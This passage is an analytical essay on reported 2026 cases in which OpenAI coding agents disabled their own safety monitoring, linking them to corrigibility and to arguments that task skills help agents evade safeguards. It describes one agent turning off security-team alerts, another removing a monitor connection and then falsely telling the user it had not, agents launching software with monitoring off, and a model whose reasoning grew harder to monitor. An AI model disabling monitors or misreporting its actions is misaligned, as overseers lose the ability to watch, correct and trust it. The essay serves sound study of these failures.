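In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents disabled safety measures during ordinary programming work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent had been told not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and later treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The other agent was moving a program to a new system and removed its connection to a monitor so that the code would match an example. The agent then told the user that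 it had not removed the monitor.

Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. On a very loose reading they were following orders, but they failed to preserve safety measures. The second agent also made a false statement about what it had done. An agent that thought it might be flawed would have had a reason to ask before touching the monitor.

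The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. Because OpenAI happened to find these cases, they can't be used to estimate how often obedience and care for safety measures fail to occur together.

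The cases fit Yudkowsky's argument that the skills that help an agent finish its work also help it get past safeguards. Three months earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had reported that persistence helps long-running models solve hard problems but also gives them more opportunities for unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access to one such model after new kinds of failure. It judged that it could reduce the problem, and restored limited access after further alignment work and closer monitoring.

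Two properties related to corrigibility also moved in opposite directions between OpenAI's models. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in OpenAI's evaluations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, but its written reasoning had become harder to monitor. This is only weak evidence against a single disposition, because a model that writes down less of its reasoning can be harder to monitor even if it is just as willing to accept correction.
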